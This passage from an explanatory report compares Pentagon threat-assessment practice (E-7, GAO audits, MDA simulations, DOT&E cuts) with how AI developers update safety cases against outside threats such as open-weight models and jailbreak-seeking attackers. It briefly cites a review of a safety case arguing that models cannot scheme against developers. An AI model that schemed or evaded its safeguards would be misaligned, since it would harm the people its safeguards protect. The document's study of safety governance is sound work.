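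Politics then helped keep the program alive. Six former Air Force chiefs of staff and nine other retired four-star generals joined the Air & Space Forces Association in asking Congress to reverse the cancellation. Congress required the Pentagon to spend $1.1 billion completing the two prototypes and to report on the program by early May 2026, according to *Pentagon Relents, Seeks Funds for E-7 Wedgetail* in the association's Air & Space Forces Magazine.

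The Pentagon again left the E-7 out of its original budget for fiscal 2027, but in May 2026 Hegseth asked the White House to restore the money. Defense One's *In reversal, Hegseth now backs E-7 radar plane* (2026) reports that he blamed earlier attempts to cancel the program on a "divest-to-invest mindset", which means giving up some weapons to pay for newer ones. He also told Congress that the aircraft had "a place on the battlefield", according to Breaking Defense.

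The Air Force prepared a $1.5 billion budget amendment for the E-7 and planned for seven aircraft, the two prototypes and five production models (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Asking for $1.5B to Fund E-7 in 2027*). In June the House mostly backed the proposed transfers of money but refused to take some of it from the Navy (Novelly, 2026, *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail*). By August the Air Force was looking for companies to build training devices for the aircraft (Singsit, 2026, *US Air Force launches market research for E-7 Wedgetail flight trainers*).

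On the public evidence, budget priorities and politics explain the two decisions better than a change in the threat does. Hegseth's explanation for the reversal concerned how the Pentagon spends its money and did not depend on enemy missiles becoming weaker or the design becoming harder to hit. This conclusion is uncertain, because Air & Space Forces Magazine found the reasons for the reversal unclear and the relevant intelligence may be secret. The survivability concern could also have been sincere in 2025 but mattered less in 2026 than the need for a radar aircraft.

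If the 2025 warning was correct, the Air Force is now accepting a risk that its own department once gave as a reason to cancel the program. The Air Force could make the decision easier to judge by separating the threat from the cost. Even if the record were classified, officials could write down the chance of a hit they assumed in 2022 and in 2025, and the limits on where the aircraft may fly. Testers could then compare those assumptions with results from the prototypes, and reviewers could see whether a later change of mind came from new evidence about the enemy or from a new budget.

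## What audits found when the system was used

The Pentagon publishes most of its rules for threat assessments but little about how well they work. The best outside evidence comes from GAO, whose auditors can read classified files and interview the people who write and use the assessments. GAO examined the supply of threat information in 2016 and 2019. In 2025 and 2026 it examined the testers who check weapons against the threat.

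### The 2016 audit of intelligence support

When GAO carried out its first audit, programs still relied on the older threat reports, called STARs, and the VOLT reports that replaced them existed only as pilots. The auditors read the rules and interviewed officials across the department, including officials at six of its 80 major programs, with at least one program from each of the four services. GAO warned that findings from the six could not be generalized to the rest, so they show which problems can occur but not how common they are. The findings on training and software are firmer because they concern service-wide arrangements that auditors could check directly.

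Officials from several offices told GAO that a STAR could take nine months to produce and that program managers used it mainly to meet a documentation requirement before a milestone meeting. A program could therefore follow the rules without letting the threat influence its design. The Air Force office planning a replacement for JSTARS, an aircraft that tracks ground vehicles by radar, found the reports too long, too fragmented and too general to use.

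The people who carried threat information to the programs had very uneven training.

| Service | Positions supporting weapons programs, July 2016 | Training for the work |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 243 | Required classes, a four-day specialist course and a year's experience |
| Army | 73 | An annual specialist course, optional because money for travel and training was short |
| Navy | 59 | No formal training across the service, though some commands ran their own |
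| Marine Corps | 11 | An online course on buying weapons, learning on the job and, from 2016, a version of the Air Force course |

Some of the department's courses on weapons buying admitted these analysts only when seats were left over, because the department did not classify their jobs as acquisition jobs. An analyst could therefore know a lot about enemy radars but little about when a program finalizes its design, and so deliver a good warning too late.

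GAO also found that nobody had to rank requests for intelligence mission data, the radar signatures and similar information that a weapon uses in service. Programs listed the data they needed by availability rather than by how badly the weapon needed it. A senior group that the department had set up to deal with such data never met. A newer task force proposed four levels of importance, ranging from data whose absence would cripple a mission with no workaround to data that would hardly be missed. The Air Force tried the method on 150 of its data needs. GAO expected the intelligence agencies to keep handling requests in the order they arrived until such rankings were required.

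DIA was meanwhile spending almost $2.5 million on the first version of the VOLT system, but had no plan to explain it to users or collect their opinions. Some Army and Navy officials thought it would be a STAR on a website and did not know that its contents would be updated. Another Pentagon office was spending about $1.2 million on software to send requests to the intelligence agencies, although the services had not said they needed it and nobody had agreed to pay the $3 million to $5 million a year it would cost to run.

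The department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. GAO has closed three of them:

- DIA showed the VOLT system to users at three working group meetings and updated its threat library five times in response.
- The department finished the request software in 2019, found in trials that it was not useful enough, and canceled it.
- GAO had asked for certifications for the intelligence staff who support programs. It accepted a 2020 rule requiring the department to provide them with training.

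The recommendation on ranking mission data remains open. Newer rules require the ranking, but GAO is waiting for the department to revise its main directive on the subject.

### Late assessments at the Missile Defense Agency

The Missile Defense Agency (MDA) develops the sensors, interceptors and command systems that the United States would use to shoot down ballistic missiles. An outdated threat assessment can be especially damaging to its work, because its weapons have to hit the enemy's missiles. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019), the public version of a classified audit, describes what happened when demand for assessments rose while the intelligence agencies were switching to VOLT reports.

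Foreign ballistic missile flight tests increased from about 70 in 2005 to nearly 180 in 2016. When a new missile appears, MDA asks for a technical assessment of its size, performance and appearance to sensors. Each assessment can take analysts a year or longer. Intelligence officials told GAO that they had received no extra staff for this work and that they thought MDA asked for more detail than it needed. MDA replied that it often could not tell in advance which details would matter.

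To compile its first VOLT report, MDA needed new threat modules on six countries. The existing assessments dated from 2014 to 2016. MDA had requested updates in 2016 and 2017 and expected them in 2019, when the existing assessments would be three to five years old. Department policy called for updates every two years. DIA was replacing the old documents because it lacked the resources to run two production systems at once. The reform was meant to give programs newer information, but the changeover had the opposite effect on this one. The DIA officers who helped design the reform had reported in 2017 that authors could deliver a VOLT report within 90 days, but that was only possible once specialists had written the modules.

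MDA kept working while it waited, and recently made design decisions for some weapons using the old assessments. GAO warned that those weapons might have gaps in their capabilities, but the public version of its report omits their names and does not establish whether any gap appeared. MDA also sent the intelligence agencies one-off requests to fill in missing information, which gave the analysts more work and delayed the modules further.

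MDA then asked for new modules every year instead of every two years. For six countries, that would mean six updates a year instead of an average of three. Two intelligence centers said the request was unrealistic with the staff they had. Programs that want more than the standard service are generally supposed to help pay for it, as the Air Force was doing for one of its programs, but MDA had not offered any money.

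Some of the delay was avoidable without new staff. MDA kept one list of requests for assessments of countries and another for assessments of particular missiles. The second list ranked 119 missiles in 2018. Many of the same experts worked on both lists, but they couldn't tell whether the top request on one mattered more than the fifth request on the other. They handled requests in the order they arrived.

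Suppose an intelligence center starts the year with two requests from MDA that will take four months each. MDA needs a country assessment for a design decision in June and data on a missile for a test the following year. If the center handles requests in the order they arrive and the missile request came first, the country assessment will be ready at the end of August, two months late. If the center does the country assessment first, both will be on time. With a single ranked list, analysts would know to do the country assessment first.

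MDA said that separate lists were easier to manage because different offices handled the two kinds of request, and that it discussed priority changes informally. These discussions sometimes worked. In January 2019, for example, MDA and the National Air and Space Intelligence Center agreed to give one missile simulation a lower priority. But analysts who did not take part in the discussions would have had only the two lists.

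### Exemptions and unvalidated simulations

When the department created MDA in 2002, it exempted the agency from the standard requirements process so it could field limited defenses quickly and improve them later. In most major programs, intelligence analysts help decide which enemy capabilities could defeat a weapon and which threats it should face in tests. MDA made most of these choices itself. Its officials told GAO in 2018 that the intelligence agencies should supply good information on time and let MDA decide which threats each weapon should be designed to counter.

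MDA has a good reason to want some freedom, because it must prepare for missiles that no enemy has yet tested. Intelligence officials accepted this but disagreed with MDA's suggestion that they did not understand how far missile capabilities could go. They also said they could not see which enemy capabilities each MDA weapon was designed to defeat. That made it harder for them to know what changes to look for. Critical intelligence parameters (CIPs) are supposed to solve this problem for other programs.

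MDA also built its own computer simulations of enemy missiles. Department policy required DIA to validate them, but DIA had not validated any that MDA had built since 2004. The intelligence agencies had simulations too, but these were generally incompatible with MDA's software and less detailed than MDA needed. The intelligence agencies had told MDA that they lacked the staff to build the large number of simulations it wanted.

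MDA officials believed that the intelligence agencies would not validate another organization's simulations. Intelligence officials replied that they could if they knew in detail how MDA had built them. MDA considered that impractical because analysts would have to sit beside its engineers as they built the simulations. But JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the government, had concluded in 2010 that MDA engineers and intelligence analysts needed to work that closely to prepare for new threats.

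The simulations may still have been accurate. MDA checked them internally, and in some ground tests the independent testers could trace them to intelligence assessments. In another, they could certify only some of the simulations. Intelligence officials worried that MDA's engineers were making their own judgments about enemy missiles and losing the caveats attached to the original estimates. For example, analysts might think a missile probably carries four decoys but could carry ten. If engineers enter four and drop the caveat, a defense that can handle only six decoys will pass every simulated attack.

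MDA and the intelligence agencies met often about threat simulations, but intelligence officials did not get enough information from the meetings about the simulations' assumptions and intended uses to validate them. GAO counted 93 meetings from January 2015 to December 2018, about two a month, with peaks in early 2016 and early to mid-2018. According to MDA, the cooperation helped engineers simulate several newly observed missiles quickly. The two sides began separate talks on validation in April 2018, met five times that year and produced an initial plan.

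Outside validation matters more when the people building a simulation have a stake in the result. GAO cites a 2008 article that described pressure to tailor simulated enemy missiles to the defense MDA could currently build. The article came from the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center that helped MDA simulate threats. In an internal memorandum in April 2018, MDA's director wrote that the agency's culture tolerated inadequately vetted simulations.

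There can also be pressure to overstate the threat, because a more frightening missile can justify a larger budget. MDA designed its weapons against capability ranges drawn from several simulated missiles. Suppose one missile is fast but has no decoys, and another is slow but has ten. A range that covers both may also include a fast missile with ten decoys, which no enemy owns. Preparing for that missile could be sensible foresight or an excuse to buy an oversized interceptor, and MDA should not be the only judge of which it is. GAO's public report gives no example of anyone deliberately changing a threat estimate in either direction, so there is evidence of pressure and weak checks, but not of deliberate distortion.

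### What the department changed

The department agreed with all three of GAO's recommendations in 2019, but initially promised little. On priorities, it said MDA would keep following its established processes, which GAO had just found inadequate. It also objected that the report might lead readers to think MDA never validated its simulations internally. GAO replied that it had left out the internal checks because they were no substitute for validation by DIA.

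More substantial changes followed, and GAO has since closed all three recommendations as implemented. MDA now presents a ranked list of its needs at quarterly meetings, where the intelligence agencies present their production plans. In June 2023 intelligence officials told GAO that the meetings had significantly improved coordination. Their account is good evidence of improvement because the intelligence community had complained about the old arrangement.

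MDA also involved the intelligence agencies in setting the threat requirements for the Next Generation Interceptor, a planned weapon against missiles aimed at the United States. But in 2024 GAO was still urging MDA to monitor changes in the threat and update those requirements if necessary, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Issues Report With Recommendations to Help MDA Meet Next Generation Interceptor*. In September 2024, 22 years after MDA received its exemptions, the under secretary responsible for acquisition required it to give the intelligence agencies the information they needed to watch for relevant threats.

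To address validation, MDA and the intelligence agencies set up a permanent Joint Threat Modeling Program in 2022 to develop simulations together. GAO closed this recommendation because the new process should produce realistic simulations. Its public update does not give the number of simulations DIA has validated, so outsiders cannot tell how much the process has produced.

### Fewer people to oversee the tests

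In December 2025 GAO reported that the department's policies for testing weapons did not fully reflect four practices that GAO recommends: involving testers early, testing repeatedly as a design develops, collecting users' opinions throughout, and using digital twins and threads (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025). A digital twin is a computer copy of a weapon that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one, and a digital thread links the records of its design and testing. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to GAO, as of March 2026 the department had still not carried out a recommendation it had accepted to plan repeated tests around digital twins.

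These practices would help when threats change. If the enemy fielded a new missile, testers could simulate it against the twin before arranging a flight test. But the result would depend on the simulated missile as well as the simulated aircraft, so a program with an excellent twin could still have MDA's problem.

The independent test office, DOT&E, has lost much of its staff since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its workforce and eliminate functions that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the office's authorized civilian positions before and after the cuts.

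| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total of these units | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The full cut was probably larger than the table shows. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorized positions before the order, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that Hegseth cut nearly 100. The table may omit units that the reorganization abolished.

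DOT&E also oversees fewer programs. Its list fell by about a third, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. But positions in the four warfare areas fell by more than half, from 62 to 28. Staff told GAO that they had more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. They pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, where threats such as jamming can change quickly. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

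Some programs left the list because they finished testing, merged or were canceled, and others because DOT&E decided it no longer needed to oversee them. Leaving the list can weaken a program's threat baseline as well as its testing, because a smaller program can lose both its guarantee of a separate VOLT report and DOT&E's say in what the report covers. The public figures do not show how many programs lost them.

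Programs on the middle tier of acquisition, the faster route for prototypes and early fielding, receive even less outside scrutiny. According to Defense News, DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. DOT&E staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live fire tests. GAO made no formal recommendations but suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programs.

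Hegseth's order projected savings of $300 million a year. He later defended his wider reform of weapons buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Buying weapons faster can reduce the danger to troops, because a weapon that arrives five years sooner will face a threat closer to the one its designers had in mind, and troops who wait for a perfect weapon have to fight with an older one. But this is true only if the new weapon works against the enemy they meet, and Hegseth cut the office that independently checks whether it does.

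GAO found a greater risk of undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. That is only mildly reassuring a year after the reorganization, because many of the affected weapons have not been used in combat and fewer people are available to document their faults. By May 2026, DOT&E had not delivered a report on the effects of the reorganization, although Congress had required it within 60 days of a spending law taking effect.

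### Secrecy and what the public cannot see

On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The public could learn from these unclassified reports which weapons performed badly in tests. Bloomberg first reported the removal, according to *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, by the Ukrainian news site Babel. A defense official told Federal News Network that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

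The concern is reasonable, because a single report may reveal little, but 25 years of them could show which faults the services repeatedly fail to fix, and AI makes such patterns much easier to find. Publishing the reports was safer when an enemy needed a team of analysts to read them all. But removing old reports does little to help, since any serious adversary could have copied them years ago. POGO found that many of the files were still on the department's website on August 17 for anyone who knew the address, and it has published its own copies. Restricting future reports would protect more information, but the public would also lose more.

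POGO argues that the removal appears to break the law, because one statute requires DOT&E to produce an unclassified annual report with no limits on distribution, and another requires the department to post its reports to Congress online. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross pressed Hegseth to reverse course. A letter published in August by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites GAO's findings on the staff cuts. The department also restricted these reports after the September 11, 2001, attacks, but at that time it gave journalists paper copies.

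GAO's own work is also becoming less public. In July 2026 the Pentagon refused to let GAO publish its annual report on the F-35 fighter, saying the whole report was controlled information. A GAO official said this had not happened in two decades of such reviews, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026).

Little has ever been published about CIPs. None of these audits gives the number of CIP breaches, the number of reviews that followed, or how many reviews led to a new design, a restriction, a waiver or a decision to accept the risk. In 2016 the services were still writing guidance on how to develop and monitor CIPs, so there may have been few breaches or reviews to count. Ten years later, outsiders still cannot compare the department's threat forecasts with what enemies built.

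Public evidence therefore cannot show whether the system prevents many failures or misses them. Few breaches would be reported either if intelligence centers forecast every dangerous change and programs adapted in time, or if the centers had too few analysts to notice breaches. GAO could distinguish between these cases with access to the classified records, but it has not tried to do so in its published audits.

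The department could release some totals without naming a weapon or an enemy missile. Each total would help expose a failure that the audits found or that secrecy now hides.

| Failure | A total that would help reveal it |
|---|---|
| Too few analysts | Share of threat modules more than two years old |
| Exempt programs | Number of programs without a current VOLT report of their own |
| Unvalidated substitutes | Share of simulated threats used in tests without DIA validation |
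| Pressure to overstate or understate a threat | Number of estimates raised or lowered after a program saw a draft |
| Secrecy about outcomes | Number of CIP breaches, completed reviews and resulting changes |

Even totals can reveal information to an enemy. If it introduced only one new missile in a year and the department reported six breaches, it might guess that the missile caused them. Publishing five-year totals would reduce this danger, and Congress could receive the yearly figures in secret.

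## Threat assumptions in AI safety cases and how they are updated now

The Pentagon writes its most important assumptions about an enemy as thresholds and records which requirements depend on each one. AI developers also make assumptions about the outside world, but they usually write them in words and scatter them through safety cases, company policies and risk reports. Most of these assumptions concern attackers, the tools attackers can get, the ways people can improve a model after release, or the defenses others have in place. The examples below are invented, but published documents contain assumptions of each kind.

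| Subject of the premise | Example | Outside change that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Only people with little training will try to misuse the model | A well-funded group starts trying |
| Other tools | No freely downloadable model can do the same task | A rival publishes one |
| Improvement after release | Outsiders will not get much more out of the model than its developer did | Somebody finds a better way to train or prompt it |
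| Defenders | Companies repair known software flaws before attackers use them | Attackers learn to use new flaws within hours |

### What developers assume about the outside world

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, describes two kinds of attacker who might use AI to make chemical or biological weapons. For known weapons, the attacker is someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, it is a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs, which without AI would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A filter that stops a student may not stop a team that can spend months looking for a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic expects its protections against the less skilled group to stay good enough, but offers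 no guarantee against "an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

Attackers can also use other models, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which the developer cannot recall or monitor once downloaded. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

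A single figure for the gap between open-weight and closed models can mislead a developer who cares about one dangerous skill. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, and it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. A safety case that assumed open-weight models were half a year behind would have been of little use for that skill.

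A model can also become more capable after release, because users can give it new tools, more computing time or further training. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accepts that outsiders may work harder to draw out a model's abilities than the company did in testing, so it calls for cautious tests. It makes an exception for AI research, because the company does "not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into ML R&D" than it does. Google DeepMind therefore treats its own progress as evidence of how much its models can speed up AI research. This assumption is reasonable for one of the world's largest AI laboratories, but it could become false if a government or rival outspent the company.

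Premises about defenders are sometimes deliberately pessimistic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that required stronger safeguards for one dangerous capability partly because there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". If defenses did improve, the company would have been more cautious than necessary and might lose customers, but this would not endanger anyone. Wrongly assuming that defenders will cope, however, makes a safety case unsafe, so anyone with limited time to monitor external premises should start with the optimistic ones.

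Some premises are hard to find because developers have built them into a capability threshold. Google DeepMind sets its main thresholds by working out the foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. That minimum depends on how difficult the remaining steps are. Suppose a model reaches a threshold only if it can help with both the design of a toxin and the laboratory work. If an automated laboratory began taking orders from anyone, help with the design alone could be enough to cause severe harm. The threshold would then be too high, because a model that could help only with the design would still fall below it.

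*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) recognizes this problem. Besides new jailbreaks, its reasons to revise a safety case include the possibility that the non-AI parts of an attack become easier.

### How quickly a premise can change

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched the open-weight model Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. At the time, Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) compared it with one of Anthropic's leading models. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed about 14 weeks later. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

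Suppose another developer had written in July that the best downloadable model could solve only a third of such tasks, so the safeguards on its own stronger model denied attackers something valuable. The claim about downloadable models was false by the end of October, even though the developer's own model and safeguards had not changed. If the developer reviewed its safety case every six months, it might not have noticed until January.

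Moonshot achieved this gain even though it had removed security-related material from two stages of training to limit the model's hacking skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want its open weights to push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, so removing it reduced a 57-point gain by 9.5 points.

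The result also bears on the premise about improvement after release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model already trained on a large body of data. Because K3's weights were open, other groups could also have trained it further, although few have enough computing power to match Moonshot. A safety case that relied on K3's score of 33.3% would also have needed to consider what K3 could do after further training.

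Watching Moonshot alone would not have been enough, because a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot. A safety case must account for the best tool an attacker can get from anyone, so somebody has to track every serious developer of open models.

The score does not directly measure how often real attacks would succeed. The tasks used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choice. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw would have no such hint. But Linux's source code is public, and a published repair often shows where the flaw was, so the test resembles an attack on a computer whose owner has not installed the repair. A safety case that uses the score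 to estimate successful attacks therefore needs a premise about how many computers defenders have left unrepaired.

A real attack also takes more than one working exploit. Government testers found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for such work in June 2026, completed 11 and the leading American models averaged 28.5 (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself if somebody directed it and gave it initial access. That conclusion is more useful to a safety case than a percentage because it identifies which defenders are at risk and what an attacker still has to supply.

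Evidence from human trials goes out of date differently because the trials take so long. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

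The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous requests, so the result reflects how much the models could help a novice rather than how well their developers restrained them. A developer could reasonably have cited the result in a safety case for a model of that period as evidence that AI had not made laboratory work easy for beginners.

Even then, the evidence would have been weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Only nine people finished, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, meaning the AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five laboratory tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, again with wide uncertainty. More people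 in the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

The trial has become less relevant as models have improved. Participants struggled with molecular cloning partly because the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A later model that got these right could remove an obstacle even if novices were no more skilled. AI already helped more with computer work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on a set of these tasks from about 5% to over 17%. An argument that novices cannot make a virus therefore relied heavily on the difficulty of the laboratory work.

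The trial also blocked email and messaging, so participants could not ask an expert for help or pay somebody else to do the work. It therefore did not test what would happen if a laboratory sold that service.

The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the results were published in February 2026. AISI estimated that open models generally trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. If the same lag applied in biology, open models had probably caught up with the models in the trial by the time the results were published. The trial is still good evidence about mid-2025 models and unaided beginners. A developer who cites it for a model released in late 2026 needs a separate reason to think that more than a year of progress has made no difference.

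### Safety cases that developers keep revising

In a dynamic safety case, software would do some of the routine checking that keeps the argument current. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes one form, which it calls a living safety case. Developers attach measurements called safety performance indicators to the claims in the argument, date each piece of evidence and link it automatically to earlier versions.

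Suppose a safety case claims that a model's safeguards block at least 99% of dangerous requests. Software could test the safeguards every night and raise an alert if the rate fell to 98%. It could also find every other claim that relied on the same test, so engineers would know what to reconsider. This would save a lot of work after a model update, when many test results may go out of date at once.

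However, this living safety case is designed mostly for changes to the AI system itself, such as model updates, retraining, new data and new tools. It also uses incident trends, which may reveal a new kind of attacker, but only after something has gone wrong. A nightly test of a developer's own safeguards would not detect that a rival had published a model with no safeguards.

Makers of automated vehicles already use similar indicators. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes how a breached indicator, a new law or standard, or a new safety mechanism can prompt a change to a vehicle's safety argument. For breached indicators, the main source of evidence is data from vehicles on the road. This data works well as a warning about the outside world because the vehicles are constantly driving in it. For example, if electric scooters become popular in a city, the cars there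 will soon record them.

An AI company can learn much less about its attackers from its usage records. The records might show someone asking a model for help with a toxin, but not the same person using a downloaded model at home or ordering from a laboratory. A dynamic safety case therefore also needs information from outside the company to cover changes in what attackers do elsewhere. Software could find the claims that depend on a changed premise, but people would still have to discover the change and judge how much it mattered.

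*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) goes further than the living safety case in this respect. The review examined an argument that certain Google DeepMind models could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals against their developers' wishes. It recommends that every safety case for an AI system in use list the events that require a new assessment, including new threat intelligence. The review also found that Google DeepMind had not defined the system it planned to deploy or its boundary. Without that boundary, a developer cannot make a complete list of external premises, because it is unclear which premises are external.

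### When developers have to look again

The European Union's voluntary code for the most capable general-purpose models has the broadest duty to update. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer that signs the code to explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, and to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

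This is the closest equivalent in AI to a critical intelligence parameter. A developer could write, for example, that its argument fails if any downloadable model solves half the tasks on a particular hacking test. If that happened, the developer would have to do a full risk assessment and update its report. But the code does not require developers to state their conditions as numbers or to include outside threats, so a developer could also write conditions too vague to check.

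The developer must also update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its explanation. The code's examples include serious incidents with similar models and developments that make earlier test results a poor guide to real use. An automated laboratory open to anyone could qualify, because it would make the novice trial a poor guide to what novices can achieve. An outside change can therefore require an update under the code, even if the model stays the same.

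The regular schedule is weaker. Developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip this if a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. The exception saves paperwork, but it applies when a regular check on outside threats would be most useful. If attackers improve while the model stays the same, the developer still has to update its report, but only if it notices the improvement.

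The code does give developers ways to notice when their threat assumptions are out of date. In each full assessment, they must gather information that does not come from the model. Suggested methods include studying other models on the market, forecasting trends and interviewing experts. After release, developers can watch public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. The code also recommends making an executive who does not run research or products responsible for monitoring risk. That executive would have less reason to ignore bad news, but would still work for the company.

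Once a developer finds grounds for an update, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish it, and then normally five business days to give it to the AI Office. The first deadline has no fixed length, so it could prove shorter or longer than the 75 days the Pentagon's 2018 manual allowed for settling a breach. The European Commission's powers to request information and order recalls were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers may comply with the law behind the code in another way.

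Anthropic has a more regular schedule. It promises a risk report every three to six months, covering its threat models, the evidence about its own AI models and its protections. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Both triggers concern Anthropic's own models, so if a rival published a dangerous open-weight model, Anthropic could respond at once, but its policy would not require a public analysis before the next regular report.

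That wait could last about seven months. A report may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before its publication, and the next report may appear six months later. If the rival's model came out the day after that date, it might not be discussed until the next report. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. The policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances, so no outsider routinely confirms the company's view of the threat the way DIA does for a large weapons program.

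Google DeepMind assesses a new model before releasing it to outside users. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version's abilities have improved enough to undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. The company also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn it when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next assessment. These resemble the alert level for the imaginary strike aircraft, except that they track the abilities of the company's own model instead of an enemy's radar. The company may test more often if progress in AI makes its safety margin look too small. It also considers outside information, but the trigger for a full new assessment is a change in its own model.

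OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including biology and chemistry. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company planned to publish reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards at launch. It can also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided the overall level of risk does not rise. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May on meeting European and Californian rules, but kept the framework as the foundation of its approach.

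| Rules | Main trigger | Regular interval | Who decides | Is an outside change enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Good reason to think the case for accepting the risks no longer holds | Six months for top models, with exceptions | The developer, with the AI Office receiving the report | Yes, if it seriously weakens the case |
| Anthropic | A more capable or riskier model of its own | Three to six months | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not for an early public analysis |
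| Google DeepMind | A new model, or a much more capable version | Periodic review of the framework | The company's own governance bodies | Not for a full new assessment, though it may lead to more tests |
| OpenAI | A new model launch | Each launch | OpenAI | It can justify changing the requirements |

The companies' emphasis on their own models is practical because a developer knows when it has trained a new model and can test it before release, while news about attackers may be late, incomplete or wrong. Frequent launches also bring frequent reviews, so a company that releases a better model every three months may discover outside changes during those reviews. But a company loses this protection when it keeps selling an older model without improving it. The rules can also change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

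### When a rival's model makes a release easier to justify

A better model from a rival can make it easier for an AI developer to argue that its own release is acceptable, because it can say that attackers already have something similar. In a weapons program, by contrast, a better enemy missile makes it harder to argue that an aircraft will survive.

Suppose a group has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack with the tools it can already get, and a 4% chance with a developer's new model. Releasing the model would add three percentage points. If a rival then publishes a model that raises the group's chance to 3%, the developer's release would add only one point, even though the overall danger has grown.

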